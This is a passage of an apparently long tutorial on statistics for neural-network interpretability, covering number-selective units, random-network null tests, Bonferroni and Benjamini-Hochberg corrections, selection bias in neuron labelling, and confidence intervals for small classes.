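A dispute about number sense in neural networks shows how badly a misread non-significant result can mislead. In 2019, Nasr and colleagues reported that a network trained only to classify photographs had developed units that respond to the number of dots in a picture, regardless of how the dots look. *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang and Wu, 2020) describes the test Nasr and colleagues used. It had 336 pictures, seven for each combination of 16 numbers of dots, from 1 to 30, and three styles. One style had dots of random size and spacing, another kept the total area and density of the dots constant, and the third used various shapes spread over a constant area.

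Nasr and colleagues then ran a two-way analysis of variance on each unit. This gives one p-value for number, one for style, and one for the *interaction*, which tests whether the effect of number depends on style. They called a unit number-selective if p was below 0.01 for number and *above* 0.01 for both style and the interaction. Of the 37,632 units in the final convolutional layer, 3,601 (9.6%) met these criteria.

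Zhang and Wu repeated the analysis with more pictures. With 20 per combination, the share of number-selective units fell to about 2%, and with 80 it fell to zero. On the original 336 pictures, 12.8% of the units in an untrained network with random weights were number-selective, more than in the trained network. This share also fell rapidly with more pictures. They concluded that the original finding was an artefact of testing so many units on so few pictures.

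The collapse is a serious problem for the original claim, but I don't think Zhang and Wu explain it correctly. If no unit responded to number or style, and the test's assumptions held, a cut-off of 0.01 would let about 1% of units meet the rule by chance at any sample size. The observed shares of 9.6% and 12.8% are far too high for this, and zero is too low.

The requirement for non-significant results is a better explanation. Suppose a unit responds strongly to number and very slightly to style, so that the variance between styles is a hundredth of the random variance within each group of pictures. With 336 pictures, the effect of style has about a 16% chance of being significant, so most such units meet the requirement. With 3,840 pictures, or 80 per combination, the effect is significant more than 99% of the time, so almost all of them fail it. The units are the same in both cases, but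 the requirement treats a failure to detect an effect of style as evidence that there is none.

We can't conclude from the original test that the units are insensitive to style, or from the collapse that they are insensitive to number. An equivalence test for style, with a stated maximum effect, would have accepted more of the nearly invariant units as the number of pictures grew.

Zhang and Wu's better evidence for their scepticism comes from a network they trained to recognise numbers. In that network, 68.4% of units met the same rule, and about 60% still did with 100 pictures per combination. Units can therefore pass in large samples if their responses are stable enough across styles, which the responses of the photograph classifier's units were not. But even the number network's skill was narrow, as its accuracy fell from 95.6% to 64.2% when the dots varied 50% more in size.

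Other researchers treated the presence of number-selective units in untrained networks as a discovery. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*, shuffled the weights within each layer of a trained AlexNet and found number-selective units in the result. They suggested that this might help explain how newborn animals can have a sense of number. The original group later found such units in the untrained version of its own network too (*Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network*). That version differed from the trained one in some ways, such as having more variable responses and more units that preferred very small or very large numbers.

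*Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows that the count of selective units can reveal little about the effects of training. In AlexNet, 7.7% of units in the layer they studied were number-selective before training and 5.7% after it, but an index of how sharply these units were tuned rose from 0.569 to 0.948. Cho and colleagues also trained classifiers on the layer's activity to compare pictures. Training the network barely changed the classifiers' accuracy at picking the picture with more dots (84.5% before and 85.4% after). But when they had to pick the picture with the higher proportion of white dots, in pairs where that picture had fewer white dots in total, accuracy rose from chance (49.9%) to 60.6%.

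### Comparing a trained network with random ones

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this kind of comparison into a formal test, the random-network null:

1. Choose a measure of success, $T$, such as a classifier's accuracy, and calculate it for the trained network.
2. Make $B$ networks with the same architecture and random weights, and repeat the whole analysis on each of them.
3. Count the random networks that do at least as well. If there are $b$ of them, the p-value is

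$$p = \frac{b + 1}{B + 1}$$

This is the permutation-test formula, with random networks in place of shuffled labels. With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0099, and a result is significant at 0.05 only if at most four of them do at least as well as the trained one.

The paper applies this to *probes*, simple classifiers or regressions that predict a property of the input from a layer's activations. Each trained model competes with 100 random ones:

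| Task and model | Compared with guessing | Compared with random networks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is a film review positive? (BERT) | Every layer is much better | No layer is significantly better |
| What part of speech is a word? (BERT) | Large effects | Only the middle layers are significantly better, with much smaller effects |
| Where is a named place? (Pythia-160m) | Much better even before the first layer | The final layers are clearly better |

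For the place names, the random models kept the trained *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that represent each token before the first layer. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude, and still explained about 38% after passing through random layers. The final layers of the trained model scored about 25 standard deviations above the random models, so those layers add something. But this version of the test doesn't measure what training contributed to the embeddings, because every random model has them too.

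The paper claims that no dead salmon artefacts can remain if all the weights are random. That is slightly too strong, because a random network tested against other random networks would still be significant up to 5% of the time at a cut-off of 0.05.

To test single neurons, we can compare whole layers, because neuron 17 in a random network doesn't correspond to neuron 17 in the trained one. For class A, we would find the neuron in each random network that is active on the most class A images, recomputing the top-5% threshold for every neuron. As an invented example, suppose the best neuron in the trained layer is active on 12 of the 50 class A images, and 30 of 100 random networks have a neuron active on at least 12. The p-value is then (30 + 1)/(100 + 1), or 0.31. This also accounts for picking the best of 512 neurons, since we do the same in every random network.

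Even a neuron that scores higher than every random network can have the wrong label. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four ways in which an explanation can fail. *Estimation error* includes noise from a small sample and uncorrected searches through many tests. *Misspecification* means that the best available explanation still fits badly, for example if a neuron responds to fur but the list of labels contains only animals. *Non-identifiability* means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well. If every cat in a dataset is on a sofa, for example, the data can't show whether a neuron responds to cats or to sofas. The fourth is a *mismatch* between the measure and the claim, as when a probe can read a class from a layer and someone concludes that the network computes it. According to the paper, standard statistics can deal with estimation error, and comparisons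 with random networks can deal with much of the mismatch. Neither would show whether the neuron responds to cats or to sofas.

### Random networks carry class information

The main objection to the random-network null is that random networks contain real information about classes, because random layers scramble their input without erasing it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes this point about part-of-speech information, much of which is already in the token embeddings and survives random layers. So a layer that fails the test may still contain this information.

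Single units can carry such information too. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* reports units in random networks that are selective for 39 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet. In *Randomly connected networks generate emergent selectivity and predict decoding properties*, Sederberg and Nemenman (2019) found the same in simulations of brain tissue. They fed irregular pulses, at a low or a high average rate, to 14 networks of randomly connected cells. For each cell, they calculated an AUC for telling the two rates apart and compared it with the range that contained 95% of the AUCs from shuffled labels. If the cells had carried no information, about 5% of their AUCs would have fallen outside this range. On average, 36% of the excitatory cells' AUCs did, and the share varied from 14% to 82% across networks.

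These are mostly not false positives. The average cell had an AUC only about 0.04 away from 0.5, but classifiers that used all the cells in a network distinguished the two rates with 69% to 86% accuracy. Still, the cells weren't specialists, since an average of 22% of them gained or lost significance when Sederberg and Nemenman changed the pulse rates slightly.

The right null hypothesis therefore depends on the claim. Someone who wants to use a neuron to detect a class needs to know how well it does so on new inputs, even if a random network would do as well, so a minimum-effect test is suitable. But a claim that the network has *learned* to recognise the class requires a comparison with random networks. The 36% of cells in the simulation could legitimately pass a label-shuffling test, even though nothing had trained them to respond to pulse rates.

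*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also lists milder forms of randomisation, including random rotations of a layer's activations. A rotation replaces each neuron with a random mixture of all the neurons but preserves all the information a linear probe could use. If the best neuron for a class beats the best mixture from almost every rotation, this is evidence that the class lines up with individual neurons. For claims about single neurons, I think this null hypothesis is often more relevant than completely random weights.

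### Exchangeable neurons

We can also compare a neuron with the other neurons in the same network. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) does this for TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The paper uses hospital emergency records to look for neurons associated with particular diagnostic codes. Its null hypothesis is that neurons and codes are *exchangeable*, so that no neuron has a special association with any code.

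For each code, they ranked all the neurons by *mutual information*, a measure of association that is zero when two things are unrelated. With 12 layers of 192 neurons, there were $N$ = 2,304 neurons. The rank-based p-value $\hat{p}_{\text{tail}}$ is the share of neurons with an association at least as strong, so the top neuron gets $1/N$. They call $-\log \hat{p}_{\text{tail}}$ the neuron's *surprisal* for the code. Its *selectivity* $s$ for a code is that code's share of the neuron's total surprisal over all $C$ codes, and under the null hypothesis it has a p-value of $(1-s)^{C-1}$. To correct for testing two measures on every pair of neuron and code, they multiply the smaller p-value by the number of tests, which is a Bonferroni correction:

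$$p = \min\left(2NC \times \min\left(\hat{p}_{\text{tail}},\ (1-s)^{C-1}\right),\ 1\right)$$

The rank-based part can never pass this correction. Its smallest possible value is $1/N$, and multiplying this by $2NC$ gives $2C$, which is at least 2 however many neurons there are and which the formula caps at 1. Knauer and Rodner acknowledge that ranking reduces the test's power, so that significance effectively depends on selectivity alone. But the rank-based part has no power. For every code, some neuron has to rank first even if all the associations are noise, so ranking first out of 2,304 is not evidence of an association when we have searched all 2,304.

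For each of four prediction tasks, they tested the pair with the best balance of surprisal and selectivity:

| Prediction task | Code | Surprisal | Selectivity | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transfer to intensive care | Congenital conditions | 6.13 | 0.73 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Hospitalisation | Transport accidents | 5.80 | 0.62 | 0.0057 |
| Death in hospital | Transport accidents | 5.80 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
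| Critical outcome | Transport accidents | 7.74 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

Two of the four are significant. The neuron for critical outcomes ranks first for transport accidents, which gives it the highest possible surprisal, but its p-value is 1.

The significant results could also have another explanation. In the intensive care task, a surprisal of 6.13 means the neuron ranked fifth for congenital conditions, and its selectivity of 0.73 means all the other codes together contributed only about 2.3. With 24 codes at this level of the classification, that is about 0.1 each, so for a typical other code, roughly 90% of neurons had an association at least as strong. The p-value assumes that a neuron's ranks for different codes are independent. But a neuron whose activation hardly varies could rank near the bottom for almost every common code, and then a single high rank, perhaps for a rare code with noisy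 estimates, would make it look highly selective. Knauer and Rodner list scarce data and dependence between codes among the limitations of their test.

Surprisal and selectivity both depend only on ranks, so neither measures how strongly the neuron is associated with congenital conditions. It could rank fifth out of 2,304 because it tracks the diagnosis fairly well, or because nearly all the neurons respond almost no differently when the diagnosis is present.

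## Testing thousands of neurons against thousands of classes

The invented layer has 512 neurons and the dataset has 1,000 classes, which makes 512,000 pairs to test. If no neuron had anything to do with any class, a cut-off of 0.05 would still let through about 25,600 pairs. (The real number would be somewhat lower, because exact tests on small counts reject less often than the cut-off allows.)

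A search this large fills the list of significant pairs with false positives (*multiplicity*) and makes the pairs at the top of the list look better than they are (*selection*). The standard corrections address multiplicity but only part of the selection problem.

### Two error rates

Suppose we reject $R$ null hypotheses and $V$ of them are actually true. The *family-wise error rate* (FWER) is the probability of making any false rejection at all, and the *false discovery rate* (FDR) is the average share of rejections that are false:

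$$\text{FWER} = P(V \ge 1) \qquad \text{FDR} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{V}{\max(R, 1)}\right]$$

*Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (Carlson, 2025) gives an example with about 10,000 sparse autoencoder features, of which 100 really differ between two groups of texts. With an uncorrected cut-off of 0.05, the false discovery rate would be about 83% even if the tests found all 100.

Someone who wants to claim that a single neuron responds to pneumonia should control the family-wise error rate (FWER), but a false discovery rate (FDR) of 5% or 10% is usually acceptable for a shortlist for further experiments. Carlson compromises by controlling the *k-FWER*, the probability of making $k$ or more false rejections.

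### Bonferroni and Holm

The *Bonferroni correction* divides the cut-off $\alpha$ by the number of tests $m$, or equivalently multiplies every p-value by $m$ and caps the result at 1. Each test of a true null hypothesis then has a chance of at most $\alpha/m$ of giving a false positive. The chance of at least one false positive is at most the sum of these chances, which is at most $\alpha$. This holds however the tests are correlated.

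For class A, the result depends on how many tests we count and on which p-value we start from:

| | Original p-value | Corrected for 1,000 classes | Corrected for 512,000 pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fisher's exact test | 4.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0049 | 1 |
| z-test | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.00018 |

Correcting for 1,000 classes is enough if we chose this neuron before looking at the data. If we found it by searching the whole layer, we have to correct for all 512,000 neuron-class pairs, and the exact p-value is then no longer significant.

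The z-test's p-value remains significant after both corrections, but only because it was about 14,000 times too small. Bonferroni correction doesn't fix an inaccurate p-value, and it makes the inaccuracy matter more by moving the cut-off far into the tail. Suppose all 1,000 classes had 50 images each and no neuron responded to any class. The corrected z-tests would reject the null hypothesis whenever a neuron was active on 11 or more of a class's images, which would still produce about 15 false positives.

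Using accurate p-values reduces power. With the exact test, class A would need at least 15 active images out of 50 to pass the correction for 512,000 pairs. If the neuron's true rate on class A were 0.24, it would be active on at least 15 images only about 20% of the time. It would pass the correction for 1,000 classes about 68% of the time, and a single uncorrected test about 99% of the time.

*Holm's method* is a slightly more powerful version of Bonferroni. It sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with $\alpha/m$, the next with $\alpha/(m-1)$ and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its cut-off. Like Bonferroni, it controls the FWER under any correlation between the tests. There is no reason to prefer Bonferroni, but the gain from Holm's method is tiny here. Even after 1,000 rejections, the cut-off has risen by only 0.2%.

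Both methods are stricter than necessary when tests are correlated. If half the neurons in the layer were exact copies of the other half, there would be only 256,000 different tests, but both methods would still correct for 512,000. Related classes, such as "dog" and "terrier", also make the correction too strict, but to a lesser degree.

### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

The *Benjamini-Hochberg procedure* controls the FDR. We sort the p-values from smallest to largest, find the largest rank $i$ for which

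$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{i}{m}\, q$$

and reject the hypotheses ranked 1 to $i$, where $q$ is the FDR we are willing to accept. To see why this works, suppose we reject everything with a p-value of at most $t$. We should expect no more than $mt$ false positives, so if there are $i$ rejections, the false share is roughly $mt/i$ at most. The procedure picks the most generous cut-off that keeps this estimate at or below $q$.

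Whether class A passes now depends on the other pairs. With $q = 0.05$, it passes if at least 51 of the 512,000 pairs, including this one, have p-values no larger than its own, 4.9 × 10⁻⁶. Only two or three pairs would have p-values that small by chance, but a layer with many neurons that respond strongly to some class would have enough of them for class A to pass.

This also makes the results easy to misuse. If the layer contained 1,000 unmistakable pairs, the procedure would also let in about 50 chance findings. The list would be about 95% correct, but the weakest pairs on it could be mostly false, so a 5% FDR for the list does not mean that any given pair has a 5% chance of being a mistake.

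Correlation matters more here than for Bonferroni. The original guarantee assumes independent tests, and a later extension covers certain kinds of positive correlation. Two neurons that are active on many of the same images tend to be positively correlated. But if each image has only one label, an image that activates a neuron counts towards only one class, so the tests for different classes are slightly negatively correlated. With 1,000 classes, this negative correlation probably does little harm, though the guarantee doesn't strictly cover it. Carlson rejects methods that rely on a known form of dependence, because the relations between autoencoder features are too complicated.

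The *Benjamini-Yekutieli* version is valid under any correlation, but it divides $q$ by $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/m$, which is about 13.7 for 512,000 tests, so most of the extra power disappears. With either version, false positives can still occur in clumps. If 100 neurons are near-copies of each other, a class associated with one of them by chance will be associated with all 100. The FDR is the share of false positives among the significant results, averaged over many possible datasets, and the share in our dataset may be much higher.

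### Permuting the labels and keeping the best result

A permutation test can control the FWER and take account of the correlations at the same time:

1. Shuffle the labels among the images, moving all the labels of an image together, and leave the activations alone.
2. Repeat the whole search over 512,000 pairs and record only the best result.
3. Do this many times, and compare each real result with the collection of best results.

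If $b$ of $B$ shuffles produce a best result at least as good as a given pair's, the corrected p-value for that pair is $(b+1)/(B+1)$. Copies of a neuron don't make the correction stricter, because they never change the best result. With 999 shuffles, corrected p-values can go as low as 0.001, whereas calculating a separate permutation p-value for each pair and then applying Bonferroni would take over 10 million shuffles before any pair could pass.

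We should take the smallest exact p-value as the best result in each shuffle. If we used the highest share of active images instead, tiny classes would dominate. With 512 neurons and a hundred classes of five images, we should expect one or two cases per shuffle in which four of the five images are active by chance, and Class A's 24% would not stand out against 80%. Exact p-values avoid most of this problem. We also have to shuffle whole sampling units, which means whole bursts if the photographs were taken in bursts.

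Carlson uses a related resampling method, developed by Romano and Wolf, to control the k-FWER. He proves that it works when features far outnumber texts, as with 10,000 features and a few hundred survey responses, provided $k$ is small. He counts a feature as present in a response if it is active on any token, so each response gives one observation per feature.

### Why the best label looks too good

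Suppose a neuron is active on 5% of images regardless of class, and there are 1,000 classes with 50 images each. On average, the neuron will be active on 2.5 images per class, but the highest count for any class will usually be 8 or 9. A researcher who labels the neuron with that class will report that it is active on 16% or 18% of the class's images, over three times the base rate. On new images from the same class, the share would fall back to about 5%.

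The ordinary p-value for 9 active images is about 0.0008. It is wrong for this class because it assumes the class was chosen in advance, and this one was chosen for having the highest result among 1,000. Bonferroni corrects the p-value to about 0.76, which is a fair summary of the evidence. Corrections for multiple testing change only the p-value, so the 18% estimate is still inflated.

Estimates for real associations are inflated in the same way. If several classes have similar true rates, the one that ranks first is likely to be one whose sample rate was above its true rate by chance.

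### INVERT's search and its p-values

INVERT, short for Inverse Recognition, is a good example because it combines a search for the best label with a significance test. Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023), in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, use it to find the label with the highest AUC for a given unit. Their main probing dataset is the ImageNet validation set, which has 50,000 images in 1,000 classes of 50. They add 473 broader categories, such as "truck", for a total of 1,473 single labels. The search then goes as follows:

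1. Score each label and its negation, and keep the best $B$.
2. Join each of these to every label and every negation, using AND or OR, and keep the best $B$ of the results.
3. Repeat step 2 until the formula reaches a chosen length.

With $B = 3$ and five labels per formula, INVERT scores about 74,000 formulas for each neuron.

Bykov and colleagues run a Mann-Whitney test on the label their search selects, to check that it "is not merely a random occurrence". In one figure, a deliberately poor label for a neuron has a p-value of 0.35, while each of INVERT's single-label explanations has p < 0.005. They use a cut-off of 0.05 for the labels in their later figures. They describe no correction for searching through many labels, and they choose the labels and calculate the p-values on the same images.

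With 1,473 labels to choose from, about seven should have p-values below 0.005 by chance, roughly half of them with an AUC above 0.5. INVERT picks the label with the highest AUC, so it will nearly always find one of these. Even if we count only the 1,000 classes that don't overlap, a neuron that ranked the images at random would get a label with p < 0.005 about 92% of the time, and the label's AUC would typically be about 0.63. Passing the reported threshold therefore doesn't show that the neuron responds to the chosen label.

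The labels may still be right, because a p-value reported as "below 0.005" can be far smaller than that. For one neuron in ResNet18, an image classifier, INVERT found the label "recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck", which covers 150 images and has an AUC of 0.96. Its p-value is below 10⁻⁸⁰, so it would still be tiny after being multiplied by 74,000. Bykov and colleagues provide much better evidence for the method than the p-values they report by testing it on the output neurons of three ImageNet classifiers, where the right label is known. INVERT chose the right label for 73% to 87% of these neurons.

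INVERT also has a limit on class size. For a formula to qualify, the share $T$ of images that match it must satisfy

$$\alpha \le T \le \beta$$

where $\alpha$ here is the minimum share and not a significance level. The defaults are $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 0.5$, so normally there is no minimum. Bykov and colleagues also try minimums of 0.2%, 0.5% and 1%, or 100, 250 and 500 images. Any of these excludes the individual classes, which have only 50 images each, unless the formula joins several of them with OR. Their reason is that without a minimum the search tends to settle on a single class, which makes for a precise but narrow label. With a minimum of 1%, the truck neuron gets a broader label about public transport and motor vehicles, and its AUC drops to 0.82.

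The limit also has a statistical benefit, because small classes can get high AUCs by chance. In a dataset with 1,000 classes of five images each, the best label for a randomly behaving neuron would have an AUC of about 0.88, compared with 0.63 for classes of 50. Formulas can create tiny classes where none existed, because "A AND B" may match only a few images. A formula that matches one image has a perfect AUC if that image activates the neuron most strongly. INVERT may have produced formulas with very few matches when Bykov and colleagues applied it to a layer of ResNet18 using a collection of labelled scenes. Going from one label per neuron to two raised the average AUC from 0.896 to 0.997 but lowered the average intersection over union from 0.006 to 0.002.

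### Choosing on one part of the data and testing on another

The usual remedy for selection bias is to split the data. We use one part to choose each neuron's label and the other to calculate that label's score and p-value. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend this for neuron labels in general. Each neuron then needs only one test on the second part, so a layer of 512 neurons takes 512 tests instead of 512,000. All the data from a sampling unit has to go into the same part.

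Splitting the data reduces our chance of detecting a real response. Suppose all 1,000 classes have 50 images, and our neuron responds only to class A, with a true rate of 0.24. If we use half the images to choose a class, class A will have about 6 active images out of 25. The highest count among the other 999 classes will usually be 5 or 6, so we will choose class A only about half the time. When we do, a test on the other half of the images will be significant at 0.05 about 88% of the time. Overall, we find class A a little over 40% of the time, compared with 68% if we use all 50 images and correct for 1,000 classes. If we split class B's five images, one half would have only two.

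So if we only want to know whether an association exists, and we can count the tests, correcting for multiple tests on the full dataset may be the better choice. But splitting the data also gives an estimate of the share or AUC that selection hasn't inflated, and it works even when nobody can count the tests, for example if a person thought of a label after looking through images, or a language model wrote one.

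Neuroscientists argued about the same problem in 2009. Many brain-imaging studies had searched the brain for places where activity correlated with a measure such as a personality score, then used the same data to report how strong the correlation was in those places. Critics called this *circular analysis* or "double dipping", and said that some of the reported correlations were too high to be believable. Defenders replied that many of the studies had corrected for the number of places searched, so the correlations were unlikely to be pure chance. Both points can be true, because a properly corrected search can show that a correlation exists, but the estimate of its size in the place where it looks strongest is still biased upwards. In the same way, a neuron label can have a properly corrected p-value and an inflated AUC.

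### Corrected tests of sparse autoencoder features

Some recent work on sparse autoencoders uses both corrections and held-out data. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng et al., 2025) introduced HypotheSAEs, a method for finding what distinguishes, for example, popular headlines from unpopular ones. It trains an autoencoder on numerical summaries of the texts, selects features that predict the outcome, and has a language model describe each feature in words. Each description becomes a hypothesis, such as that headlines mentioning surprise get more clicks.

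The hypotheses are then tested on texts that were not used in the search. A second language model marks which of these texts fit each hypothesis, and a regression tests whether each hypothesis helps predict the outcome when the others are included. With 20 hypotheses per dataset, the Bonferroni cut-off is 0.0025. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* reports that 45 of 60 hypotheses passed across headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches in the US Congress, compared with 20, 23 and 24 for three competing methods. When HypotheSAEs produced 100 hypotheses about the speeches instead of 20, it found 33 significant ones.

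Many of the effects are small. The 15 significant hypotheses about headlines had individual AUCs between 0.51 and 0.58, and were significant partly because there were 4,400 held-out pairs of headlines. The tests also evaluate only the descriptions, so they show that mentions of surprise predict clicks without showing that the feature responds to them.

Movva and colleagues connect the two with an inequality. Let $S$ be the difference in the average outcome between texts that have a property and texts that don't. For outcomes between 0 and 1, the value of $S$ for a description and the value for its feature can differ by no more than

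$$\delta = \frac{1 - \min(\text{recall}, \text{precision})}{\min\bigl(P(\text{description absent}),\ P(\text{feature not active})\bigr)}$$

where precision and recall measure how well the description matches the feature. Their average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.84. At that level, $\delta$ is at least 0.16, while the significant differences for headlines were between 0.09 and 0.26. The inequality alone would therefore guarantee little, which makes the held-out test of the descriptions necessary.

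*Knockoffs* are an alternative for correlated features. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) gives each feature an artificial twin that has the same correlations to the other features but no information of its own about the label. A regression then uses all the features and twins to predict the label, and each feature is scored against its twin. A feature that adds nothing to the prediction is as likely to score below its twin as above it. The number of features that score far below their twins estimates how many of those scoring far above do so by chance.

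Enkhbayar applied this to 512 features of Pythia-70M, a small language model, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews. The method selected 129 features for sentiment at a target FDR of 10%. Choosing the 512 most active features beforehand did no harm, because that step ignored the sentiment labels. The artificial twins are a weaker point because their construction assumes roughly normal activations, which is a poor fit for features that are zero most of the time.

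Enkhbayar also describes the other 75% of features as "noise or spurious correlations", which doesn't follow. A feature can fail because there is too little data, or because it repeats information from other features. Two identical sentiment features could both fail this test, since neither adds anything to the other.

Khera, in *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, reports that knockoffs selected none of 89 features in GPT-2 small, while a version of Benjamini-Hochberg that is valid under any correlation selected six at 0.05. (Khera tested what happens when a feature is switched off, not its relation to a class.) The knockoff result may say little about the features. The standard rule accepts a list only if

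$$\frac{1 + \text{number of wide losses}}{\text{number of wide wins}} \le q$$

With $q = 0.05$, that requires at least 20 wins even if there are no losses. If only six features matter, the rule will usually return nothing.

A feature's association with a class can also be a poor guide to its effect on the model's output, even after a correction for multiple tests. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) selected features with the Benjamini-Hochberg correction on 7,063 prompts and measured their effects on 1,755 others. For the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", the model gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Switching off the top-ranked of 39 selected features barely changed this, but switching off the 23rd raised it to 0.403. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing the results, but they found the same kind of mismatch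 across four models.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) measures how often a label passes such a check on held-out data. It uses 60% of the data to train the autoencoders, 20% to label each feature with the next token it is most associated with, and the last 20% to test whether removing the feature harms predictions of that token more than other predictions. Of 405 strongly associated features, 45% passed, compared with 0.5% of control features that were active about equally often. The test used an ordinary cut-off with no correction for the number of tests, so about 10 of 405 features would pass by chance. Only about two of the controls passed, so the missing correction can't explain the 45%.

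## What can be learned about a class with few examples

The invented neuron is active on two of the five images in class B, or 40%. If it were active on one more or one fewer, the share would be 60% or 20%. A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the data, but for a class this small, the interval depends noticeably on the formula used to calculate it.

### Three intervals for a share

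Let $\hat{p}$ be the share of the class's images that activate the unit and $n$ the class count. For 95% intervals, $z$ is 1.96. The best-known formula is the *Wald interval*, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors:

$$\hat{p} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

The standard error here is calculated from the observed share of active images. If a small class happens to have too few active images, the estimated rate is too low, and usually so is the standard error. If none or all of the images are active, the interval has zero width, even when the class has only five images.

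The *Wilson interval* tests each possible true rate $p$ using the standard error that $p$ itself would produce, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, and keeps the rates within 1.96 standard errors of the observed share. Solving for the two limits gives

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}} \pm \frac{z}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}$$

The *Clopper-Pearson interval* uses exact binomial probabilities instead of the normal curve. Its lower limit is the rate at which we would see this many active images or more 2.5% of the time, and its upper limit is the rate at which we would see this many or fewer 2.5% of the time.

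| | Class A (12 of 50) | Class B (2 of 5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wald | 0.12 to 0.36 | −0.03 to 0.83 |
| Wilson | 0.14 to 0.37 | 0.12 to 0.77 |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.13 to 0.38 | 0.05 to 0.85 |

The three intervals nearly agree for class A. For class B, the Wald interval includes impossible negative rates, and the other two have very different lower limits. The Clopper-Pearson limit is 5.3%, barely above the 5% base rate. The Wilson limit is above 10%, although a neuron with a true rate of 10% would be active on two or more of five images 8% of the time. Wilson's formula uses the normal approximation, so it has the same weakness as the z-test when expected counts are low.

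An interval's *coverage* is how often it contains the true rate over many datasets. Suppose the neuron has nothing to do with a class of five images, so its true rate is 5%. There is a 77% chance that it is active on none of them, in which case the Wald interval runs from 0 to 0. This "95%" interval contains the true rate only 22.5% of the time, whereas the other two contain it 97.7% of the time. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) reports a smaller gap for samples of 20, with coverage averaging 85.1% for Wald and 95.3% for Wilson across different true rates.

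A larger class doesn't reliably improve the Wald interval's coverage. In an example from Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, the true rate is 0.5%, and coverage falls from 94.5% with 591 observations to 79.2% with 592. If the observations are images, the interval for one active image out of 591 just reaches 0.5%, while the interval for one out of 592 just misses it. Exactly one image is active about 15% of the time, so coverage drops by that amount.

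For samples of 40 or fewer, Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a similar Bayesian interval. They call the Clopper-Pearson interval "wastefully conservative" because its coverage is often well above 95%. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) considers both Wilson and Clopper-Pearson reasonable and describes the drawback of Clopper-Pearson as modest.

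Wilson's coverage, however, can fall well below 95% when the true rate is near zero. With three images and a true rate of 6%, coverage is only 83%, because a single active image already produces an interval that excludes 6%. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) claims that Wilson's coverage is close to 95% even with three observations and extreme rates, but this example contradicts that. Low rates are common for neurons, and the usual claim is that a rate is *above* some base rate, so the lower limit matters most and Clopper-Pearson is the safer choice.

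With either method, small classes give wide intervals. If the observed share is 40%, the Wilson interval runs from 12% to 77% for 5 images, from 28% to 54% for 50, and from 36% to 44% for 500.

These intervals are for a class chosen in advance. Yan and colleagues derive a margin of error that holds for all the candidate classes at once, so it still applies to whichever class a search selects. For 1,000 classes of the same size and 95% confidence, their margin for P(active | class) is

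$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2 \times 1{,}000 / 0.05)}{2n}}$$

This is 0.33 for 50 images. For five images it is 1.03, which is wider than the range from 0 to 1, so the guarantee gives no information.

### When no image activates the unit

Suppose a third class also has five images and none of them activates the neuron. If the true rate is $p$, this happens with probability $(1-p)^5$. To find the highest rate that is still plausible, we set this probability to 5%:

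$$(1-p)^5 = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/5} \approx 0.45$$

The neuron might be active on 45% of the class, nine times its base rate, and still not activate on any of the five images. If it activates on all five, the true rate could be as low as 55%.

In *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, Carter and Woolson (2004) derive the general formula, $1 - \alpha^{1/n}$, for small medical trials in which no patient has a particular side effect. They warn against concluding from such a result that the treatment is harmless. The same caution applies to listing the classes a neuron "ignores".

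The *rule of three* is a simpler approximation. If none of $n$ independent images activates the unit, the 95% upper limit on its activation probability $p$ is about $3/n$. This follows because $\ln 0.05$ is about −3 and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. For 50 images the rule gives 6%, and the exact answer is 5.8%. For five images it gives 60% instead of 45%, and for two images it gives 150%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* therefore limits the rule to samples larger than 30. In smaller samples the rule overestimates the limit, so it won't make a unit look less responsive to a class than the data justify.

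Correlated images are a more serious problem because they make the limit too low. Fifty photographs from ten bursts may tell us little more than ten independent photographs, for which the exact limit is 26%. The rule also applies only to a count of zero and a one-sided confidence level of 95%. For 99%, the 3 in the rule becomes 4.6.

We can also use the exact formula to plan a study. If no image of a class activates a neuron, we need at least 59 images to conclude that the neuron's activation rate on that class is below the 5% base rate. Class A has 50 images, so we couldn't have concluded this for class A even if none of them had activated the neuron.

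### Classes too small to test

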